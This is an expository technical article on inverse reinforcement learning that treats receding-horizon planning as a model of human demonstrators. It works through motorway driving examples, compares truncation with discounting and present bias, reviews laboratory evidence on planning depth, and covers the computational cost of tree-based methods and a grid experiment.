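# Receding-Horizon Planning as a Model of the Demonstrator in Inverse Reinforcement Learning, with Evidence from Driving

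## Background: inferring what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. But for many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward down. Most drivers could not say how many metres of following distance they would give up to arrive a minute earlier, yet their driving depends on some such trade-off. Recordings of driving are plentiful, and an inverse method searches for a reward that would account for them.

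The search depends on an assumption about how the demonstrator (the person or program in the recordings) plans. The usual assumption, called the full-horizon model, is that the demonstrator plans over the whole future, either optimally or optimally with some random error. The alternative examined here is receding-horizon planning, in which the demonstrator looks a limited number of steps ahead, acts, and plans again. A researcher might adopt it because it takes less computation, because it predicts behaviour better, or because people actually plan that way. None of these reasons implies the others, and researchers in the field do not always state which one they are relying on.

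### One driver on a motorway

Suppose a driver doing 120 km/h comes up behind a lorry doing 90. Researchers usually model situations like this as a Markov decision process. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next: the driver's speed and lane, the gap to the lorry, and the traffic in the next lane. The *actions* are what the driver can do in that state, such as braking, holding speed, accelerating or pulling out. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, so it includes events outside the driver's control, such as the lorry braking. The *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action based on how much the driver wants it; a cost function is its negative. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

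Pulling out to overtake costs some effort and risk now and pays off later, so the driver has to add up rewards over time. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With one-second steps and γ = 0.9, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 35% of its face value; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90%. The *value function* V(s) is the largest discounted total that the driver can expect to collect starting from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

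V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, P is the transition function, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The bracket is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterward, usually written Q(s, a). The value of a state is the value of its best action, which is that action's immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Because V appears on both sides, the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, which depend in turn on the values of the states after those, and so on indefinitely.

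A reward function with a separate number for every state and action would be hopeless to estimate from a few hours of driving. Most studies therefore write it as a weighted sum of *features*, measurable quantities that the driver might care about:

r(s, a) = w₁ · speed term + w₂ · gap term + w₃ · acceleration term

The speed term might be the squared difference from a preferred speed, the gap term a penalty that grows as the lorry gets close, and the acceleration term the square of the acceleration, since hard braking is unpleasant. The researcher chooses these features and estimates their weights from the recordings. This leaves only three unknowns, but the estimates depend heavily on the choice of features. If the driver also dislikes being boxed in by traffic and no feature measures that, some other weight will change to account for it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement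 Learning*, count this sensitivity to the chosen features, and to the assumed transitions, among the main difficulties of the field.

### From recordings back to rewards

The idea of inferring what a person wants from what they do is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning". In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace one line of it to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 took a control rule as given and asked which measures of performance it would be optimal for. He studied linear systems with quadratic costs, and the problem became known as inverse optimal control. From the 1980s, economists developed a parallel literature, called dynamic discrete choice, that uses much the same mathematics.

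Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every way of driving optimal. Among the rewards that fit, they preferred one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This is a sensible way to choose, but it is not guaranteed to find what the demonstrator wanted. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that may never recover the demonstrator's reward but produces a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under that reward.

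Many of the methods since then share a loop, which Arora and Doshi set out as a template. For the motorway driver it goes like this:

1. Guess the weights on speed, gap and acceleration.
2. Solve the planning problem, that is, find the policy that is optimal for those weights.
3. Compare the driving that this policy produces with the recordings.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

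If the first guess puts too little weight on the gap, the simulated car might follow the lorry at fifteen metres when the recorded driver stayed forty metres back. The next guess raises the gap weight, and the computer must then recalculate how someone with the new weights would drive.

Arora and Doshi note that step 2, solving the decision process, dominates the running time of each pass, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation. For the motorway, six such quantities could be the driver's speed, the position across the road, and the gap and relative speed of one vehicle ahead and one behind. Dividing each into twenty levels gives 64 million states. In the worst case, updating every state once with the Bellman equation takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Each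 solution takes many such updates, and the loop needs a new solution every time it adjusts the weights.

Some algorithms avoid or reduce this repeated solving. A method from economics, due to Hotz and Miller (1993), first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, it then has to solve only a handful of large linear systems, once at the start. However, as Rawat and Rust explain, noise in the first-stage probabilities carries over into the estimated weights. Other methods run the inner planner for only a few iterations each time they adjust the reward. Still, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, describe repeated solving as a requirement of nearly all the algorithms, with "several notable exceptions".

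### Noisy choices and maximum entropy

Real drivers do not do the same thing every time they meet the same situation, and a strictly optimal policy cannot account for that. If pulling out is even slightly better than braking, the optimal driver always pulls out, and a single recording of someone braking has probability zero. The standard repair is the *softmax choice rule*, also called Boltzmann rationality:

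probability of action a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum runs over all the available actions a′, and σ is a noise parameter. Suppose pulling out is worth one unit more than braking and these are the only two options. With σ = 1 the driver pulls out 73% of the time, with σ = 0.25 about 98%, and with σ = 10 barely more than half. Doubling both the reward and σ leaves every probability unchanged, so behaviour fixes the weights only relative to the noise, and many papers simply set σ to 1. (Some write the parameter the other way up, as a number that multiplies Q, so that a larger value means less noise.)

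The noise can be interpreted in two ways. In the economists' version, the driver chooses without error but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a child crying in the back seat. If these unseen influences have a particular bell-like distribution, the softmax formula follows exactly. Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 framed the problem as computing a probability distribution over reward functions, used the same formula, but in their version the randomness amounts to error in optimising. The two interpretations can give identical predictions even though they describe the person quite differently.

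*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives a similar rule in a different way. Among the probability distributions over whole paths whose average features match those of the recordings, it chooses the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond that match. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and better paths are exponentially more likely. This also simplifies step 4 of the loop, which now moves the weights in the direction of the recorded feature totals minus the totals predicted by the current weights. The search ends when the two totals agree.

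The maximum-entropy model differs from applying the softmax rule to ordinary Q values, as their example shows. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road; the other two share a road out of A and split later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A softmax rule applied at each junction gives each of the two roads out of A a probability of one half, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Recovering equal thirds from choices made junction by junction requires replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a "soft" maximum, σ log Σ exp(Q/σ), which gives a state a higher value when it has several good continuations. Ziebart and others later extended the model in this form to actions with uncertain outcomes, and Rawat and Rust show that this extension nearly coincides with the economists' model.

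Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on routes driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The reward had 22 features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. Given the start and end of 7,403 trips kept out of training, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average. The figure was 77.3% for the junction-by-junction softmax model and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route by expected travel time. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning a reward from the drivers' routes, and less came from the choice between the two probability models.

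Their algorithm also stops its backward calculation after a large fixed number of steps, but only to approximate an unlimited future. They did not propose this cutoff as a limit on how far ahead taxi drivers plan, and using a finite horizon in an algorithm does not by itself imply such a limit.

### Why the planning model cannot be left out

A recording shows only the joint result of what a driver wants and how the driver plans, so inferring the wants requires an assumption about the planning. Suppose a driver stays behind a slow lorry for a full minute with the next lane empty. Pulling out carries an immediate penalty of 4 units for effort and risk, and from the third second on, the higher speed is worth 1 unit per second. A driver who looks four seconds ahead weighs a gain of 2 against the penalty of 4, stays behind the lorry, and makes the same decision on planning again a second later.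 A driver with the same wants who looks twenty seconds ahead expects a gain of 18 and pulls out. If the recorded driver looks four seconds ahead but an analyst assumes twenty, the analyst will conclude that the driver rates a lane change as at least 18 times as bad as a second of faster driving is good, when the true ratio is 4.

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with mis-specified models, Steinhardt and Evans construct an example in which the model gets discounting wrong. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and, in a familiar pattern of procrastination, leaves it until the last. An optimal planner would do the task on the first day or never. They ran the inference on her simulated choices with a model that assumes optimal planning plus softmax noise. After six days of waiting, the model strongly favoured the conclusion that she did not care about the task. When she finally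 did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, never ruled out that she cared.

A model can predict behavior well and still be wrong about what the person wants. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts their behavior correctly on 99% of the days.

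Rawat and Rust use an even starker version of the problem, in the softmax model, to show how little can be inferred from behaviour. Set σ to 1 and define the reward of each action as the logarithm of the probability with which the driver takes it. The probabilities in any state add up to one, so the soft maximum in every state is the logarithm of one, which is zero. Future states then add no value whatever the driver does, and the softmax rule reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly for any planning horizon. But this "reward" only describes the driving, and it can fail when the transitions change, for instance on a wet road, where the same pressure on the brake takes longer to slow the car. Formal results confirm that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how they plan, so some assumption about planning has to come from outside the recordings.

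Doubts about the full-horizon assumption predate these methods. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) proposed replacing the "global rationality" of economic theory with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have. He saw no evidence that anyone performs the calculations of the classical theory in situations of any complexity. His alternative was to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and look for an action that leads to a satisfactory one. When he tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions, it cut some 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves to fewer than 100 worth examining. The name *bounded rationality* came in 1957, and Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defines it as rational choice that takes into account limits of both knowledge and computational capacity. Simon acknowledged in the 1955 paper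 that his simplifications rested on everyday observation and that establishing when people use them was a separate empirical task. Much of that task is still open for inverse reinforcement learning, where Rawat and Rust found "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents. A limit on how far ahead the demonstrator looks is one of the simplest such bounds to add to a planning model.

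## What a receding-horizon planner is, and what it is not

A receding-horizon planner adds up reward over a fixed number of steps, called its horizon and written h, before it acts and plans again. MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, built a method of inverse reinforcement learning on this planner. They define it by changing the Bellman equation so that the value function counts down:

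V⁰(s) = 0

Qʰ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vʰ⁻¹(s′)

Vʰ(s) = max over a of Qʰ(s, a)

The superscripts count the steps that remain. With none left, every state is worth zero. With one left, an action is worth its immediate reward. With two left, it is worth its immediate reward plus the highest reward the driver can expect from the last step, discounted, and so on up to h. Unlike in the ordinary Bellman equation, each V depends only on the one before it, so the calculation finishes after h rounds.

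In state s, the planner takes the action with the highest Qʰ(s, a). In the next state it uses Qʰ again, rather than the Qʰ⁻¹ it would use to continue its original plan with one fewer step left. The end of the horizon therefore moves one step further away with every decision, hence the name.

Receding-horizon planning comes from control engineering, where it is called model predictive control. Landolfi and Dragan (2018) use it to drive a simulated car in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*. Their program searches for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands that collects the most reward over a finite horizon, applies only the first command, and searches again at the next time step. Engineers use this method to control machines when a full plan would take too long to compute. In inverse reinforcement learning, the same procedure serves as an assumption about how the demonstrator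 plans.

In a simpler version of the lorry example, pulling out gives a reward of −3 in the first second and +1 in each later second, while staying behind gives 0. Without discounting, the total reward for pulling out over a horizon of h one-second steps is −3 + (h − 1), or h − 4. A driver with h = 3 values overtaking at −1 and stays behind. The calculation is the same a second later, so this driver never pulls out. A driver with the same reward function but h = 5 values overtaking at +1 and pulls out at once.

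### What lies beyond the horizon

Setting V⁰ to zero makes the planner treat all states at the end of the horizon as equally good. MacGlashan and Littman point out that when the only reward is a distant goal, such a planner behaves randomly until the goal is within h steps. The usual remedy is to replace the zero with a *terminal value*, an estimate of the reward that comes after the horizon. A chess program uses one when it looks four moves ahead and then counts the pieces on the board.

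Suppose the estimate is perfect, so that V⁰ equals the full value function V. Then Q¹(s, a) is r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), which is the bracket in the ordinary Bellman equation, so a planner that looks one or more steps ahead acts optimally. In the example with γ = 0.8, being in the fast lane is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. A driver who knows this value and looks one step ahead computes −3 + 0.8 × 5 = +1 and overtakes.

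In practice, estimates of the terminal value contain errors, and looking further ahead reduces their influence. Each step of lookahead multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so after h steps at most γʰ of it remains. For h = 5, that is about a third when γ = 0.8 and 95% when γ = 0.99. A longer horizon and a better terminal value can therefore substitute for each other, so far-sighted behaviour is weak evidence of a long horizon. For example, a commuter who has learned over the years that the outer lane is quicker may pull out early without planning the next twenty seconds.

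Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, use a terminal value of this kind. A critic, which is a neural network trained to estimate the value of states, accounts for everything beyond the first h steps. They show that if the critic is exact for the policy in use, changing h does not change the method's expected rating of an action. Their critic is not exact because it learns from a limited number of simulated episodes, so h determines how much the rating depends on explicit rewards and how much on the critic. A five-second horizon in their model therefore means something different from a five-second horizon in a model that assigns zero value to everything later.

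### Truncation is not discounting

Researchers often describe a short-sighted person as someone who discounts the future heavily, and for a single choice this can be equivalent to having a short planning horizon. For a driver with a discount factor of 0.8 and no cut-off, overtaking is worth −3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = +1, the same as for the undiscounted planner with h = 5. An observer could not tell from this one manoeuvre which kind of planner the driver was.

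The two choose differently in a second manoeuvre. The driver's exit is coming up, and a gap in the exit lane is about to close. Moving into the gap gives a reward of −1 now and +10 six seconds later. The discounter values this at −1 + 10 × 0.8⁶ = +1.62 and takes the gap. The planner with h = 5 counts only the present second and the four after it, so its total is −1 and it stays out. It would stay out even if the later reward were 10,000, whereas a discounter will accept any delay if the reward at the end is large enough.

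Kim and colleagues state the difference formally. Let w_k be the weight a planner puts on reward k steps ahead, and suppose w₀ is positive and w_k = 0 for every k ≥ h. Their Proposition 1 is that no scale c > 0 and no discount factor γ′ between 0 and 1 give w_k = c γ′ᵏ for all k. This holds because c γ′ᵏ is positive for every k, while w_k is zero from h on.

This answers a question about weights, but planners with different weights can still make the same choices, as the first manoeuvre shows. To tell truncation from discounting, a researcher needs recordings of situations like the second manoeuvre, in which something valuable lies just past the supposed horizon. The proposition also covers only the rewards that a planner adds up explicitly. In Kim and colleagues' model, the critic assigns value to later events, so those events do influence the choice.

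Many models combine a cut-off with a discount factor, and the two interact. With γ = 0.8 and h = 5, overtaking is worth −0.64, so the driver stays behind. Overtaking becomes worthwhile only when the horizon reaches eight steps. Horizons from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same discount factor and terminal value.

Truncation can average out to discounting when the horizon varies at random. Suppose that after each step of looking ahead, a driver stops with probability 0.2 and counts all later rewards as zero. A reward k steps ahead is then counted with probability 0.8ᵏ, so its average weight is the same as for a discounter with a factor of 0.8. This driver counts five steps on average. Proposition 1 rules out a match for a fixed horizon, but if someone's horizon fluctuates, ordinary discounting may describe their choices quite well when many are pooled.

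### Deadlines, noise and present bias

The phrase "finite horizon" can also refer to a fixed deadline. Suppose a driver will leave the motorway in five seconds and nothing after that affects the choice. Overtaking now is worth +1. If a van blocks the next lane for two seconds, only three seconds remain, overtaking is worth −1, and the driver decides against it. A receding-horizon planner with h = 5 that waits for the same van still looks five steps ahead afterwards, so it values overtaking at +1 and pulls out. It uses V⁵ every time and therefore always acts the same way in the same state. The driver with a deadline moves from V⁵ to V⁴ to V³, and may act differently when the same state recurs.

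A short horizon can change which action looks best to the driver, whereas random error in choice, as in the softmax rule, only makes the driver sometimes take the worse action. A full-horizon driver with γ = 0.8 values pulling out now at 1 and waiting a second at 0.8, since the chance to pull out will still be there. With the noise parameter σ set to 1, this driver pulls out in any given second with probability 55%, and would stay behind the lorry for ten seconds about once in 3,000 tries. More noise raises that figure, but never above one in 1,024, because the softmax rule cannot make the worse of two actions more likely than the better one. The driver with h = 3 stays behind every time. MacGlashan and Littman combine noise with a short horizon by applying the softmax rule to Qʰ.

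Present bias is the model most similar to receding-horizon planning. A present-biased person discounts as usual, then multiplies everything after the present moment by a further factor, say 0.5. With γ = 0.8, overtaking now is worth −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1. Overtaking one second from now, judged from the present, is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × (−3 + 4) = +0.4. So this driver intends to overtake in a second, then puts it off again when the second has passed, much as Alice does with her tedious task in Steinhardt and Evans's example. The driver with h = 3 sits behind the same lorry without ever intending to pass it. The two drivers behave identically until the gap in the exit lane appears. The present-biased driver, who must take the gap now or never, values it at −1 + 0.5 × 2.62 = +0.31 and takes it, while the driver with h = 3 lets it close.

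### Why the planner abandons its own plans

A receding-horizon planner can also fail to follow through on a plan, in its case because the window moves forward to include new events. Suppose the driver with h = 5 is considering overtaking on a stretch where the fast lane closes at second 5. Being in that lane when it closes carries a penalty of 10, and moving back behind the lorry carries a penalty of 1. At second 0 the driver counts only seconds 0 to 4, before the closure, and pulls out with a plan to stay out. At second 1 the window covers seconds 1 to 5 and includes the closure, so the best plan is now to stay in the fast lane for three seconds and move back at second 4.

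Nothing on the road has changed. The manoeuvre loses 3, gains 3 and then loses another 1, for a total of −1. A driver with h = 6, who counts one second more, would have seen this at the start and stayed behind the lorry.

Ordinary discounting does not lead to such reversals. As two future seconds approach, the ratio between their weights stays the same, so the plan that is best today remains best tomorrow unless something unexpected happens. A driver with a fixed deadline is also consistent. For the receding-horizon planner, the weight of a future second jumps from zero to its full amount when that second enters the window, and the old plan may no longer be the best. A recording of this driver would therefore show a path that the driver never planned at the outset and that is not the best under the driver's own reward. This matters for any method that treats a recorded stretch of driving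 as one complete optimal plan.

### How far ahead people plan in the laboratory

Whether people plan to a limited depth is a question for experiments, but it is hard to answer. In their review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) call planning "inherently unobservable". Researchers mostly infer it by fitting computational models to people's choices and checking which model predicts them best. The evidence that people plan to a limited depth is therefore largely that limited-depth models fit their choices.

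*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 46 volunteers moved between six states by pressing one of two buttons. Every move brought a known gain or loss, and the volunteers had learned the map thoroughly beforehand. They had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves, out of as many as 256 possible sequences. For 77% of choices, a model that searched to the end of the sequence gave the higher value to the action the volunteer took. The best model did so for 91%, measured on the same choices that the researchers had used to fit it. In that model, people may stop looking ahead at any point and are especially likely to stop after a large loss, even if a larger gain follows. The extra tendency to stop at losses appeared in 40 of the 46 volunteers, and it persisted in the groups where it cost them money.

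Kim and colleagues cite this experiment as support for truncated horizons. It does support the view that people leave out parts of the future, but the equations that Huys and colleagues fitted have no fixed cut-off. Huys and colleagues assume that people may stop searching at random at each depth and treat all later rewards as zero. They approximate this by shrinking later rewards geometrically, as with the randomly varying horizon above. The data favour incomplete search over complete search, but this comparison does not test a fixed horizon against discounting.

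Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested how people value the states where their planning stops. Their 30 subjects made two choices in a row to reach one of four final states, only one of which held a reward at any time. Each choice led to its usual state 70% of the time and otherwise to another. The reward stayed in place for about five rounds and then moved. Suppose a subject's first choice has its usual result, the second has an unusual one, and the subject finds the reward. Someone who plans through both stages will switch the first choice to make that final state more likely. Someone who plans only one stage and then relies on remembered values will repeat the first choice, because the middle state has just led to the reward.

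Subjects used both strategies, and the mixture depended on how long they had to choose. Half had two seconds for each choice and the other half had 700 milliseconds. In the fitted models, the hurried group gave significantly more weight to the shallow strategy. The raw choices mostly showed the same pattern, but the increase in shallow planning appeared only after rewarded rounds. Each group had just 15 people.

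The remembered values act as a terminal value, which this task requires because all the reward comes at the last stage. A planner that looked one stage ahead and counted zero beyond it would be indifferent between the first two options, and the subjects clearly were not. Huys and colleagues had tried adding learned terminal values to their model and found that these did not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. In their task every move carried its own gain or loss, so a planner with a terminal value of zero could still compare moves. Driving has both kinds of reward, since comfort and safety count every second and reaching the right exit counts once, at the end.

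Practice appears to lengthen the horizon. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board, chosen because skilled players can plan far ahead in it. The paper's model searches a tree of possible moves and scores the positions at its edge by a weighted count of patterns, so it too has a terminal value. For 40 people playing one another, it predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit it, far above chance. Estimated depth rose over five sessions in a group of 30 learners, and with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version. In another group of 30, estimated depth was greater when players had 20 seconds per move than when they had five, although they did not play better.

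The model fitted individual players best with a depth of four to six moves, but van Opheusden and colleagues warn against reading that number literally. The model stops searching at random, so it often keeps searching after its decision is settled. A more sensible stopping rule lowers the estimate, and the stopping threshold cannot be determined from players' choices alone. Estimated depth still increased with expertise across a range of thresholds. Researchers in this field can often establish a change in planning depth more easily than the depth itself.

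People also seem to adjust their planning depth to the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), people had to trace a path on a phone through all the gems in a grid without crossing any point twice. The analysis covered 65 participants and 90 problems. Some problems could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared each person's path up to the first backtrack with those of eight planners that differed only in depth. In each group of problems, the planner with the minimum required depth matched people best, and no single depth matched them throughout. The comparison depends on how many gems people collected before backtracking, so someone who solved a problem by spotting the overall shape of the path could also look like a planner of the right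 depth.

If planning depth changes with time pressure, practice and the task, giving each demonstrator one fixed h is a simplification, even where people do plan to a limited depth. A sharp cut-off may also be unrealistic. *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences* puts the horizon for preparing movements at about three to four, but suggests that people attend mainly to the next movement and progressively less to later ones. That pattern lies somewhere between truncation and discounting. Depths counted in movements, board moves or gems also do not convert into seconds of driving.

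The laboratory task most like driving is probably the one in *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015). Disks of different sizes scrolled down a touchscreen, and people had to touch one after another to form a path. Larger disks were worth more, and each step limited where people could go next. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people's paths were consistent with planning several steps ahead, and that people would rather look less far ahead or recalculate less often than calculate less precisely. Recalculating less often means carrying out several steps of a plan before making a new one, whereas the planner in the standard receding-horizon model makes a new plan at every step.

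## How a short horizon makes the inference cheaper

The standard inference loop solves a planning problem every time it adjusts the reward weights. For a full-horizon demonstrator, this means finding the value of every state the world can be in. A receding-horizon planner needs much less: to choose an action in one state, it only has to consider the states it could reach in the next h steps. The method that MacGlashan and Littman published in 2015, receding horizon inverse reinforcement learning, exploits this difference. (Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same name for a separate method, designed for continuous motion.)

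### From recorded actions to reward weights

The starting point was a full-horizon method. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, looked for the reward weights that make the recorded actions most probable under the softmax rule, and calculated the action values with 100 rounds of updates. MacGlashan and Littman have the same aim but apply the softmax rule to Qʰ. If πʰ(a | s) is the resulting probability of action a in state s, the quantity to maximise is

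log-likelihood = Σ log πʰ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum runs over every recorded state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took there. This *replanning fit* treats each recorded action as the first action of a new plan, so it doesn't require the demonstrator to have followed through on an earlier plan. The researcher sets the noise parameter σ in advance.

Gradient ascent then improves the weights. It calculates how fast the log-likelihood would rise with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in that direction, and repeats. For a single recorded action, the gradient is

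∇ log πʰ(a | s) = (1/σ) [ ∇Qʰ(s, a) − Σ πʰ(a′ | s) ∇Qʰ(s, a′) ]

Suppose a driver with h = 5 has one chance to overtake a lorry and stays behind it instead. Overtaking brings a penalty of c for the lane change and a reward of w in each of the next four seconds, so its value is 4w − c. Staying has a value of 0. With a first guess of w = 1 and c = 3, and with σ = 1, the model gives staying a probability of only 27%. The gradient is −2.92 for w and +0.73 for c. A step of one tenth of the gradient lowers w to 0.71 and raises c to 3.07, which raises the probability of staying to 56%.

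MacGlashan and Littman compute Qʰ recursively from the countdown equations of the previous section. To value a state with h steps left, their procedure first values every state that an action could lead to, with h − 1 steps left. Each call returns a gradient along with the value, and the procedure combines the gradients in the same way as the values. The gradient of Qʰ is the gradient of the step's reward plus the discounted average of the returned gradients.

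When the reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient with respect to the weights is the list of features. A single pass through the tree of possible futures therefore computes both a plan's value and how that value would change with each weight.

Unlike in the earlier equations, the value of a state is not the highest Qʰ, because a maximum has no well-defined gradient where two actions tie. Following Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, the procedure instead averages the Qʰ values, weighted by their softmax probabilities. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and σ is 1, the average is 0.73. With σ = 0.1 it is almost exactly 1. (The "soft" maximum of the maximum-entropy model is a different formula and gives 1.31 for the same two actions when σ is 1.)

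When the horizon is unlimited, repeated updates with the weighted average may not converge to a single answer. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether they would converge. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, then built a process with two states and two actions in which the updates have two fixed points for a range of noise settings. A tree with h levels avoids the problem because the calculation stops after h rounds. Full-horizon planning can also avoid it by using the soft maximum, because Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that those updates always converge to a single answer.

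### Counting the work

Suppose the driver has five actions, each with one certain outcome. The tree has five action values to calculate at its first level, 25 at the second, 125 at the third, and so on. The total is 155 for h = 3, 3,905 for h = 5 and 12.2 million for h = 10. These totals don't depend on the number of states in the world.

The motorway model described earlier had 64 million states, so updating all of them once takes 320 million action values. Kang proved that each round of updates multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error to 1% of its starting size can take 459 rounds, or about 147 billion action values for each new guess at the weights. The tree method with h = 5 needs 3.9 million for a recording of 1,000 decisions. But each extra step of horizon multiplies the work by five, so the tree method needs 61 billion action values at h = 11 and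 305 billion at h = 12, about twice as many as full planning.

Twelve steps may not cover much time. Kim and colleagues analyse a highway overtaking task that also has five actions. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so twelve steps cover 2.4 seconds. They consider horizons of 12 to 24 steps and train neural networks in simulation instead of searching a full tree.

Storing intermediate results reduces computation when different sequences of actions lead to the same state. On an open grid with four directions of movement, a full tree six moves deep contains 5,460 action values, but only 364 are needed if the program calculates each combination of cell and remaining steps once. Storage also limits the tree's growth, since no level can contain more distinct states than the demonstrator could reach.

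Actions with uncertain outcomes make the tree much wider. If each of the five actions can lead to ten states, every level multiplies the number of branches by 50, and five levels produce 312.5 million end points. MacGlashan and Littman suggest handling such cases with the method from *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001), which draws a fixed number of random next states for each action. With three draws per action, five levels produce 759,375 end points, even if each action has a million possible outcomes.

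Kearns and colleagues prove that the number of draws needed for near-optimal planning does not depend on the number of states. But for five actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted loss of 1, their formula gives more than 50 billion draws per action, so any practical program has to use far fewer and give up the guarantee. They also show that, in the worst case, computation must grow exponentially with the horizon. For example, if the only reward is at a random leaf of a binary tree, the number of queries needed by a planner that can only query a simulator grows as 2 to the power of the tree's depth. Keeping the computation manageable therefore depends on keeping h small.

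### From copying actions to full planning

Under the usual definition, a planner with h = 0 values every action at zero and chooses at random. MacGlashan and Littman instead use the reward function at h = 0 to score each action in each state directly, and the softmax rule converts the scores into probabilities. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a choice. It copies the demonstrator's actions without modeling their consequences.

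At h = 1, the program uses the transition function to work out where each action leads, and scores the result. As h increases, more of the behaviour comes from planning, and with an unlimited horizon the method becomes standard inverse reinforcement learning. MacGlashan and Littman describe this as a continuum between imitation learning and intention learning, and argue that a short horizon above zero can provide much of the benefit of planning with a fraction of the computation.

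If the reward function is flexible enough, the horizon does not limit which behaviour the model can reproduce. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis had earlier used gradients through a depth-limited planner to design rewards for artificial agents. They prove that with a separate reward for every state and action, a planner with unlimited depth can represent exactly the same policies as one that does not plan at all. The horizon matters when the reward has only a few features and the program enters states that are missing from the recordings. A planner can then work out an action for the new state, whereas an imitator has to rely on that state's resemblance to recorded ones.

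### The grid experiment

MacGlashan and Littman tested this on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell was empty or had one of five colours. The demonstrator was a program that planned optimally for a reward of 1 for reaching a blue cell, −10 for entering a red, green or purple cell, and 0 for anything else. The method learned from four recorded paths, using ten steps of gradient ascent. For comparison, they also trained a decision tree, which picks an action by applying a series of tests to the state.

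In two of the three tests, each program started from a new place. In the third, it started from a familiar place but the blue cell had moved. The table shows how many obstacles (red, green or purple cells) each program hit on the way to the blue cell.

| Method | First new start | Second new start | Moved goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 4 | never arrived | 0.27 s |
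| h = 0 | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived | 0.40 s |
| h = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| h = 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| h = 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

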